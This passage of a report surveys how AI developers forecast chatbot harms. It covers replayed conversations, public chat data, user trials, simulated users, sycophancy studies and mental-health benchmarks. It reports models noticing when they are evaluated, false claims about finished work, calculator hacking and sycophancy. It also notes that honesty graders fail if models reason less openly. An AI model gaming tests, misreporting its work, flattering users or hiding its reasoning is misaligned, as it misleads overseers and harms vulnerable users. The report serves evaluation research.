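Later models have been harder to convince that a simulation is real. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from several models, so the last figure isn't directly comparable. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as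 Sol (34 against 73), and the gap remained when OpenAI dropped every task in which either model showed awareness. Still, the near-perfect match Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 evidently doesn't hold for every model and setting.

### A public version for outsiders

Only a developer has its own users' conversations, so outside researchers cannot run any of this. The obvious substitute is WildChat, which contains a million conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who were given free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published.

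Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error against realised rates was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replies correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but a developer wouldn't want to base a release on it.

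Some predictions miss by far more than the average. In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran the same exercise with five OpenAI models and found that 95% of predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the realised rate, a factor of about 11. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could then mean an actual rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

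Six of the categories are tied to agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with tools. They include false claims about tools and about finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The most likely explanation is that they averaged the errors differently for the two figures, and that a few very large errors produced most of the 37-fold difference. Calculator hacking is one of the six, yet GPT-5.1 did it about as often on WildChat as in real use.

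Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge honesty. Hiding it raised the average error for misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper, and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the companion post, which covers more models. The graders don't need the reasoning to judge forbidden content, so not having it wouldn't affect an outside auditor interested in emotional reliance.

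Such an auditor is limited instead by the conversations themselves. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. All contributors knew that their conversations would be published, and few people would tell a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts or talk to it every night for months under those conditions.

WildChat allows one comparison that private logs do not. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check each reply for misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. The rankings from the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

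That agreement may mean that WildChat picks up something that also predicts dangerous behaviour, or that both methods mostly reflect ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. No other company has published realised rates to check the ranking against.

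### What replayed conversations miss

OpenAI replays only some of its traffic. The ChatGPT sample excludes everyone who has declined to let the company use their conversations to improve its models. It also excludes Temporary Chats, which people may choose because the subject is embarrassing, and any conversation with an attached file. Excluding attachments probably removes many conversations about medical and relationship problems, such as those that include a photo of a rash or a screenshot of a message from an ex-husband.

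Each replay tests a single reply from the new model, in a conversation where the old model wrote the earlier replies. Suppose GPT-5.2 has spent forty messages gently steering someone back towards their friends. A more flattering successor would enter a conversation that is already going well, and the test would not show how it would have handled those forty messages. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. That may be true of average rates but not of delusions that take weeks to build. OpenAI's separate tests with simulated users cover some of this gap.

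The forecasts also depend on the graders, and comparing forecast rates with realised rates doesn't reveal the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all bad replies both before and after release, both rates fall by half and the error factor is unchanged. The comparison hides false alarms too. The mental health grader flagged 5.2 real replies per 100,000, so it rarely raises false alarms, but nearly all of those flags could be wrong and the forecast would still look accurate. To detect dishonesty, the graders need to read the model's reasoning, and that will stop working if models learn to reason less openly.

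Replaying conversations can't reliably detect very rare disasters. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and a developer would need around 30 million replays for a 95% chance.

Williams and colleagues suggest a remedy for rare failures, which is to replay risky conversations more often than they occur and then correct for it. If $w_s$ is the share of real traffic in group $s$ and $\hat r_s$ is the failure rate found there, the overall estimate is

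$$\hat r = \sum_s w_s \hat r_s.$$

If 0.5% of prefixes come from people in distress, a random sample of 200,000 contains about 1,000 of them, and a model that fails on one in 1,000 of these would fail about once. Replaying 50,000 distressed prefixes would produce about 50 failures, enough to measure the rate and see what went wrong. The developer then multiplies that rate by 0.005 to get its contribution to the failure rate across all traffic. The team hasn't tested this with its own simulations, and it works only if a classifier can find the distressed users.

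Sampling more old conversations won't show how people will use features that didn't exist when those conversations took place. For example, if a new model can remember everything a user has ever told it, old messages won't show how people behave once they know that. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a big change in what a model can do.

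### Use since June 2026

OpenAI used the method in its safety report on GPT-5.6, forecasting from conversations with GPT-5.5. It forecast two statistically significant changes in forbidden content for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. Bad mental health replies would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies, and forbidden sexual content would rise by about as much. OpenAI didn't correct for testing many categories at once, and it used a lenient threshold, at which one in ten comparisons would be expected to look significant by chance.

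Other tests in the same report give the mental health forecast some support. When simulated users pushed the model towards bad replies, the share of failing replies fell from 18% with GPT-5.5 to 0.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both methods show an improvement, but the forecast reduction was about 40%, compared with 95% in these tests. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what will change for ordinary users.

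GPT-5.5's simulated rate of 0.03% is about six times the realised rate for GPT-5.4. Changes to the simulation may explain some or all of the difference, though GPT-5.5 also scored much worse than GPT-5.4 with the simulated users (0.820 against 0.985).

OpenAI could not fairly check whether its forecasts had warned of a decline with GPT-5.5, because it had changed its simulation so much in the meantime. It promised to prioritise such checks in future. OpenAI did check the realism of the new simulation by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Those figures do not account for changes in how people use the model, so they are not forecast errors.

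No independent team appears to have replicated the main results. An outside researcher can replay WildChat with any publicly available model, but only the company that runs the model can supply the realised rates.

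## Experiments with human users

Suppose two people ask a chatbot for help getting through their evenings alone, and it gives them the same schedule. Both follow it, but one sleeps better and rings a friend at the weekend, while the other stops seeing people altogether. If both thanked the chatbot and logged off, their transcripts would look the same, and no grader could tell which person the reply had harmed.

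Checking on users a month later would help less than it seems, because people get better and worse for many reasons. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed people two to three weeks after they had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot. About 6 to 8% had become clearly more depressed or anxious. But the rate was much the same among people who had only talked to the chatbot about their hobbies, so the advice probably wasn't the cause.

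A randomised trial builds in that comparison. Researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, and a later difference too big for luck is an effect of what the researchers assigned. The size of the groups limits what a trial can detect. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the smallest difference it will find 80% of the time is about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

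standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people vary). That is 0.40 SD with 100 people per group and 0.06 SD with 4,000. Adjusting for people's starting scores improves on this somewhat.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to nine groups. Everyone used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each group had a different combination of how they talked to it (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and what they talked about (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked). The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

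The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, but this is only a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people who are already lonely may use chatbots more. The link between trusting the chatbot and depending on it is also only a correlation.

The null result makes large differences between voice and text unlikely, but small ones are still possible. By the formula above, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 SD when comparing one third of the participants with another, and about 0.38 SD when comparing two of the nine groups. The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it can't establish whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

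Another problem with telling people what to talk about is that they may use the AI in ways they otherwise wouldn't. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same design. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among people told to discuss personal matters, but only 9.6% among people free to discuss anything. Much of the support in the first group was therefore not support people would have sought themselves. The paper concludes that AI support is better only when people choose it, but that it shifts their preferences even when they don't.

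### Larger trials of companionship and support

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their French participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day, for 28 days, with an AI tool of their choice. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants in total. In the group asked to talk to AI, loneliness and depressive feelings rose, life satisfaction fell, and people ate more dinners alone.

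This is the best evidence so far that regular personal conversations with AI can make people worse off on average. The effect may still be small. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the planned sample could detect a change as small as 0.06 SD, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 52nd. Few participants would notice a change of that size in themselves.

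It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI. The instructions made people think about their personal lives every day, and Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination. Keeping a diary might also prolong rumination, but the trial had no diary group for comparison.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to discuss either emotional matters or government policy with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The emotional group ended with slightly worse emotional health than the policy group, by 0.06 SD. Because both groups talked to an AI, the comparison helps separate the effect of what people discuss with an AI from the effect of using one at all.

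Kirk and colleagues also varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with users. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, that corresponds to this behavior, and added or subtracted multiples of it to make five versions, from cold to very warm. People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The warmer versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (an estimate of zero, with a range of 0.05 SD either way), but they made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and raised their intention to seek AI companionship by about as much.

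For every 23 people who got a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure is based on trends in questionnaire answers, not diagnoses. Sadness at parting also rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

Sycophancy seems to create a similar problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. In one, which lasted three weeks, people who used a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and less satisfied with their real social lives. When given a choice of response styles, most people picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood. That preference would have counted as a success in OpenAI's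 April 2025 A/B test of GPT-4o.

The positive results are mostly short-term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested 15-minute conversations with a friendly, empathetic bot. Knowledge at Wharton reports that one conversation reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and that the benefit appeared again when people talked to the bot daily for a week. Kirk and colleagues also saw this kind of relief, but in their trial the improvement in mood from the warmer versions shrank over the month.

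*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a longer-lasting benefit. One session with a chatbot built to change how people think about a breakup reduced their distress, measured a week later. The comparison group only filled in questionnaires, so a good worksheet might have worked as well.

The benefit can disappear when the chatbot is compared with a stronger control. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Chatting with a supportive AI "friend" reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal, while texting a randomly chosen fellow student did reduce it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect of a companion chatbot on social health, but with 183 participants it could have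 missed an effect much smaller than 0.4 SD.

None of these trials lasted longer than about a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. But nobody assigned them to use the app, and only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey.

### How often people follow AI advice

Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed personal topics said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

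The control figure is easy to leave out, but it affects how to interpret the result, because most people also try the advice chatbots give about hobbies. The trial had no human adviser, so it can't establish that people trust a chatbot more than they would trust a friend. All the answers were self-reports, and some people probably claimed to have followed advice they had forgotten.

More worryingly, people weren't much more careful when more was at stake. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% still followed the advice. People followed advice that a grading model rated as high-stakes about as often as trivial advice. A bad reply to a serious question therefore has a good chance of leading to a bad decision.

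Participants followed a lot of advice, but doing so did not bring lasting benefits. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies (by 0.09 on the study's wellbeing scale). The difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

GPT-4o rarely gave harmful advice in this setting. A filter checked each reply and replaced any it flagged as risky, and a manual review classed 0.09% of replies as potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people would have seen at least one such reply. Instructing the model to be safe made no detectable difference to that rate. But these were single conversations with ordinary members of the public. If OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT held here, a sample of this size would include one or two people showing signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

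### Medical decisions

An Oxford-led trial by Bean and colleagues compared how well models identify medical conditions on their own with how well people identify them using the same models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of the test scenarios. Among the 1,298 members of the public who worked through such scenarios, those using the models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

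*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that people with a model did no better than a control group without one. The models often named the right condition partway through, but failed to ask for a missing detail or to make sure that the person's final decision reflected the right answer. Better medical knowledge would hardly have helped, since a perfect model could have gained only about five points on the solo test, while the 60 points were lost in the conversation.

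The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, so its 34.5% figure can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots. Newer models may well ask better questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a newer test of models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The test checks whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects an unsafe plan and judges urgency sensibly when the facts are uncertain. Those are the right behaviours to check after Bean's trial, but the test has no human users, so it can't show whether the gap has closed.

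### Simulated users

Bean's team also tried simulated patients, but the simulations did not predict how badly real people would do. This matters beyond medicine because OpenAI now relies on simulated users to test long conversations about mental health and emotional reliance.

Simulated users tend to be too easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did. An evaluation with a simulated patient that volunteers every symptom in order would miss the failure that Bean found.

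*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on the hardest ones, where agents succeeded with 30.8% of real American users. A developer therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting a few points from each.

Simulation works better in some settings. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested it on maths tutoring and document writing, using 909 conversations between people and models. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style rated the assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7 (1 would mean identical rankings). That is good enough for a rough comparison of two assistants, but it does not show that simulators estimate failure rates accurately, because a simulator could rank every assistant correctly and still rate them all too highly.

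*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how researchers usually justify using simulated people. They take a study with good human data, rerun it with simulated people and check that the results agree. Some compare the full spread of answers instead of only the final estimate. This is the better check for safety work because unusual users are most at risk. Agreement on a tutoring task is also weak evidence that a simulation will match how a frightened person behaves.

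Simulated users are an acceptable substitute for real ones when a test measures the model's own behaviour, such as whether it asks about a user's friends or starts claiming to be conscious forty turns into a conversation. They are also useful for comparing versions of a model, provided someone has checked the simulator against real people on a similar task. They can't replace people when a test measures what a person understands, decides or feels. For example, a test with a simulated teenager depends on the tester's guess about what teenagers hide.

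### Fitting trials into a suite

For medical questions, an evaluation suite should score the decision the person reaches as well as the reply. For advice, the suite should record whether people acted on the advice and what happened. For emotional support, it should measure loneliness, dependence and time spent with other people, both straight after the chat and weeks later.

Questionnaires alone will miss some changes in users' behaviour. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Those people did not report revealing more about themselves than the control group did, but an exploratory analysis of their messages suggested that their disclosures rose faster from day to day. Personalisation had no detectable effect on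 most other measures.

A single session is a poor guide to the effects of repeated use. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the model's warmth affected people's wish for AI companionship after four weeks of daily use, but had no detectable effect among another 1,506 people who had one conversation and answered questions a month later. A trial of emotional reliance should therefore run for several weeks, whereas one session may be enough for a trial of medical decisions.

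Trials like these cost more than other tests, but the amount is small for a large developer. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour for sessions averaging 26 minutes, plus a $4 bonus. Payments came to about $47,000 for the 999 people who finished, and the intake survey added about $12,000. These figures exclude staff time and recruitment fees. Summarising usage logs is far cheaper, so a developer will still want to save trials for questions it can't answer from logs.

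Ethics is a harder limit, because nobody should assign a suicidal person to a chatbot that researchers expect to do worse. Luettgau and colleagues kept to one conversation and a general sample partly for this reason, and their filter removed the replies most likely to hurt someone. Making a trial safer in these ways also makes it less informative about the worst cases. Researchers can still compare a current model with a proposed improvement when they don't know which is better, with clinicians watching and a rule for stopping early. Even ordinary trials need care. Akbulut and colleagues found in a pilot that the chatbot escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main study. Afterwards, they let participants have their data deleted.

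Trials with human users are also slow. Luettgau and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and published in November 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A developer could run a trial faster, but few would hold back every update for a month to run one.

One way round this is to run the trial on a trait instead of a product. Kirk and colleagues measured how people respond to different amounts of relationship-seeking in a model, then had a model score 100 existing models for the same trait. The typical model from 2025 scored 0.28 on a scale where 0 is unmodified Llama and 1 is the warmest version. Attachment peaked at 0.5, so making the typical model a little warmer would probably increase attachment. A developer can score a new model this way in an afternoon, but the link between score and harm was measured on one older model and needs occasional rechecking.

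Developers could also learn more from the A/B tests they already run, which are randomised trials with poor outcome measures. A month later, a company could ask consenting users in both groups whether they had acted on the chatbot's advice and how often they had seen friends. The answers would arrive too late to stop the release being tested, but the company could still withdraw it or change the next one.

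## Combining the evidence into a test suite

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the fullest published example of a developer turning observed use into tests. In spring 2026, the company used a sample of real conversations to find a weakness in Claude, trained its next models to correct it, and tested whether they had improved.

### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

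The researchers sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. A classifier then picked out 37,657 of these, or about 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job, rather than for general information.

Another automated grader checked these conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side would be a failure. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

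Anthropic nevertheless worked on relationships first, because that topic produced the most failures. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, and a quarter of those were sycophantic. That is 3% of all guidance conversations and a third of the sycophantic ones. Spirituality would have to make up about 8% of guidance conversations to produce as many failures, but it is one of five topics that together account for less than a quarter of these conversations.

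Counting failures is a sensible way to choose where to start, but it gives flattery about a crush the same weight as flattery about a medication dose. Anthropic also found people asking about dosages, infant care, immigration and debt, and some said they used AI because they could not afford or get to a professional. Anthropic plans separate evaluations for these high-stakes subjects.

The researchers then looked for what set off the sycophancy. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. This explains less than it seems to. If pushback has the same effect on every topic, the extra pushback in relationship conversations would raise their sycophancy rate by only

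$$(0.21 - 0.15) \times (0.18 - 0.09) \approx 0.5 \text{ percentage points},$$

and the gap between relationships and the other topics is about 18 points. Hearing only one side of a quarrel, which Anthropic also mentions, probably matters more. (The published rates don't quite fit together either. They imply that about 10% of all guidance conversations were sycophantic, not 9%.)

For training, Anthropic listed the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote fictional relationship scenarios that included them. The model wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's published description of how Claude should behave. The scenarios reproduce a pattern from real conversations without copying anyone's messages.

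For the test, Anthropic used real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model the first part of each conversation, presenting the old model's sycophantic replies as the new model's own. This technique, called prefilling, makes the test harder because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on the other topics.

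Anthropic acknowledges that the halved rate does not prove the new scenarios caused the improvement, because many things change from one model to the next. To find out, it would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in whether their training included the scenarios. The model may have improved on other topics because what it learned from the scenarios carried over, or because some unrelated change made it less sycophantic about everything.

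The choice of test conversations also favours the new model. If two models are equally sycophantic but in different conversations, a test built from the first model's failures will make the second look better. The result is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.7 handles those known failures better, but weaker evidence that it is less sycophantic in ordinary use. Replaying randomly sampled conversations would measure that more fairly.

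### Tests made for therapy and companionship

A developer with no logs of its own can start from published tests. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) describe an early one for companionship in *INTIMA*. They searched a ChatGPT forum on Reddit for posts containing the word "companion", chose 53 detailed accounts out of 698, and listed the behaviours that came up, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 prompts based on the list. A fourth model graded each reply for traits that encourage companionship and traits that maintain boundaries, and no clinician checked its grades. All four models Kaffee and colleagues tested encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, but those models date from 2025 or earlier.

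Researchers still use INTIMA's categories. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) replaced the single grader with a panel of three models, which gave three different answers in about 1.6% of judgments. That figure doesn't include cases where two graders outvoted the third.

Tests for therapy rely more on clinicians. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a suicide-risk test from Spring Health, a mental health company. A language model plays 100 invented users, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 at no risk. A second model grades each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. It can grade a reply as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful, so the result is more informative than a pass rate. Testing one company's model costs about $220.

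Clinicians did not easily agree on what a good reply looks like. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports relatively low agreement when 15 of them rated an early set of conversations. Spring Health then revised the rubric and trained the next raters. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports that three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, with agreement of 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

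The grading models agreed well with the clinicians' consensus (0.81 for GPT-4o), but they missed between 15% and 23% of the clinicians' ratings in the most harmful category. Spring Health had also told each simulated user how openly to talk about suicide, and the clinicians' impression matched that instruction only 36.5% of the time. A test of how a chatbot handles vague hints may therefore contain fewer of them than its designers intended.

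*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of current models. It tested 33 models in 125 configurations on the same 200 invented cases, covering suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse and people at no risk. GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, at about 99 out of 100. Scores for handling risk ranged from 52 to about 96, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. Nearly every model did well at being supportive. The models differed most in whether they asked the questions needed to understand the danger, with scores from 22 to 93. Instructing a model to act therapeutically lowered its risk score in 37 of 61 comparisons, so a developer can't assume such an instruction makes a chatbot safer.

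INTIMA and the clinical tests can conflict over follow-up questions. Kaffee and colleagues count follow-up questions that prolong a conversation as a way of retaining the user, while Vowels and colleagues mark a model down for failing to ask about risk. Both rules are reasonable for the cases they were written for, but a developer that applied INTIMA's rule to people in crisis would train its model to stop asking whether they are safe.

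K-Bench's high scores also need some qualification. Pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 89.4% of the time, and the grading model matched their consensus 94.2% of the time, but a consensus is easier to match than one person because it smooths out individual quirks. Clinicians agreed only 65.7% of the time on how severe a suicide risk was. To check that the simulated patients were realistic, Vowels and colleagues compared them with 50 real conversations, none of which involved anyone at risk. Conversations stopped after 20 turns, sometimes before the model had reached a referral, and the graders then marked the referral as not applicable. A model could therefore score very well without ever referring anyone to help. That may matter because *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but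 frequently failed to refer users to resources.

Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, went furthest in connecting such tests to real use. For its August 2026 evaluation, it used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, and made its 157 simulated users more realistic. It ran more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with 2 to 36% for the newest models.

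Many of the remaining failures came from models treating a person's situation as a practical task. They still helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and occasionally with farewell notes to relatives. ChatGPT helped Sophie Rottenberg with such a note. A test suite that classifies these requests as writing help will keep missing them.

The leading models now score so closely on some of these tests that the results hardly help anyone choose between them. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compared 20 models on 610 mental health conversations taken from an OpenAI health test and found the best ones statistically tied. Less obvious cases may separate them better. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company mpathic in which signs of an eating disorder can appear as talk about discipline or fitness. OpenAI's *Introducing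 MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced a test, built with more than 80 licensed experts, that adds everyday conversations about stress and relationships because most earlier tests focused on emergencies.

### Sampling rare uses separately

None of these tests measures a failure rate for all of a chatbot's traffic, and a random sample of real traffic provides very little evidence about rare uses. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of ChatGPT messages show heightened emotional attachment, so 10,000 random messages would contain about three. If the model gave a bad reply to one in ten such messages, the sample would contain no example of that failure about 74% of the time.

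Williams and colleagues suggested replaying extra cases from rare groups and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. The same method, called stratified sampling, also works for a whole test suite. Here is an example with five groups, or strata. The shares for the last two are OpenAI's estimates, and every other number is invented.

| Stratum | Share of messages | Failure rate | Bad replies per million messages |
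|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | 92.02% | 0.1% | 920 |
| Health questions | 5.9% | 1% | 590 |
| Relationship advice | 2% | 5% | 1,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.05% | 2% | 10 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | 10% | 30 |

The overall failure rate is the sum of each share multiplied by its failure rate:

$$0.9202(0.001) + 0.059(0.01) + 0.02(0.05) + 0.0005(0.02) + 0.0003(0.10) \approx 0.26\%.$$

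Weighting by share is easy to forget. If the developer took 2,000 cases from each stratum and counted failures without weighting them, it would report a failure rate of 3.6%, about 14 times too high.

The sum is accurate only if the cases in each stratum are typical of it. Transluce's difficult simulated users and Anthropic's conversations that had already gone wrong aren't typical, so failure rates measured on them can't be multiplied by a share of real traffic. A suite therefore needs a sampled part to estimate how often the model fails and a hard part to find its worst failures, with a separate score for each.

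A stratum's share of conversations and its test cases must also use the same definition. According to epocrates, an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations found that 0.21% were about mental health, counting only those in which an identifiable real person sought help for a psychological problem. The Rutgers study put emotional support at about 4.4% of conversations. A developer that selected cases using the strict definition but took the share from the loose one could overstate that stratum's contribution about twentyfold.

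In practice, the classifier that sorts the messages will make mistakes. These don't bias the overall rate if the developer weights each stratum by the share of messages the classifier put in it and also samples from the messages it did not flag. But they make the estimate less precise, because a suicidal message misfiled under everyday tasks is as hard to find as it was before sorting.

### Adding severity

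If the developer in the example set priorities by the number of bad replies, it would work on relationship advice first and replies to suicidal users last, an order few people would accept. The usual remedy is to multiply the number of failures in each stratum by a severity weight. The weights here are also invented.

| Stratum | Bad replies per million | Severity weight | Weighted total | Rank by number | Rank with severity |
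|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship advice | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Everyday tasks | 920 | 1 | 920 | 2 | 5 |
| Health questions | 590 | 10 | 5,900 | 3 | 2 |
| Emotional reliance | 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 4 | 4 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 1 |

Suicide moves from last place to first, but only because its weight is 1,000. At 500 it would come second, and at 100 fourth. Nobody can measure how many bad cover letters are as serious as one reply that encourages a suicide, so a developer should try a range of weights and see which priorities stay the same. In this example, health questions stay in the top two at all three weights for suicide.

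Most benchmarks offer little guidance on how to weight failures by severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 14 of the 36 safety benchmarks that grade severity give a principled reason for their grades. A developer could set the weights by asking clinicians and people who have lived through such crises to judge which of two failures is worse, across many pairs. The developer could then publish the weights and revise them when trials show how much harm a given kind of reply causes.

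Weights can also depend on how serious the failure in a reply is instead of on its subject. Failing to mention a helpline and describing a suicide method fall in the same stratum, so a single weight for that stratum would treat them alike. VERA-MH's three grades avoid this. The choice of weights can change which model looks best. GeekWire reports that on mpathic's suicide test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for detecting, interpreting and responding to risk, while GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but was not always proactive enough. A developer should decide which of these it cares about before it sees the scores.

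Severity should affect how many cases each stratum gets, too. If $w_s$ is a stratum's share, $v_s$ its severity weight and $r_s$ its expected failure rate, the most precise estimate of the weighted total comes from choosing the number of cases $n_s$ so that

$$n_s \propto w_s\, v_s \sqrt{r_s(1-r_s)}.$$

The previous model's failure rates can serve as a first guess. In the example, the formula would divide 10,000 cases into about 4,000 on suicidal thoughts, 3,350 on health, 1,650 on everyday tasks, 750 on relationships and 250 on emotional reliance. A purely random sample would include five on suicidal thoughts. Because the formula optimizes only the estimate of the total, it can leave a small stratum with too few cases to be informative, so it would be sensible to set a minimum of 300 cases per stratum.

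Some failures shouldn't go into a total score. With any finite weights, a model could make up for encouraging more suicides by writing better cover letters. A developer can prevent that by setting a separate limit for each of the worst failures and holding back any model that exceeds one, whatever its total score.

### What each kind of evidence should do

Sources of evidence often seem to conflict over what to test. Companionship, for example, is rare in logs, common in some surveys and prominent in lawsuits. Much of this conflict disappears if each source is used for a different purpose.

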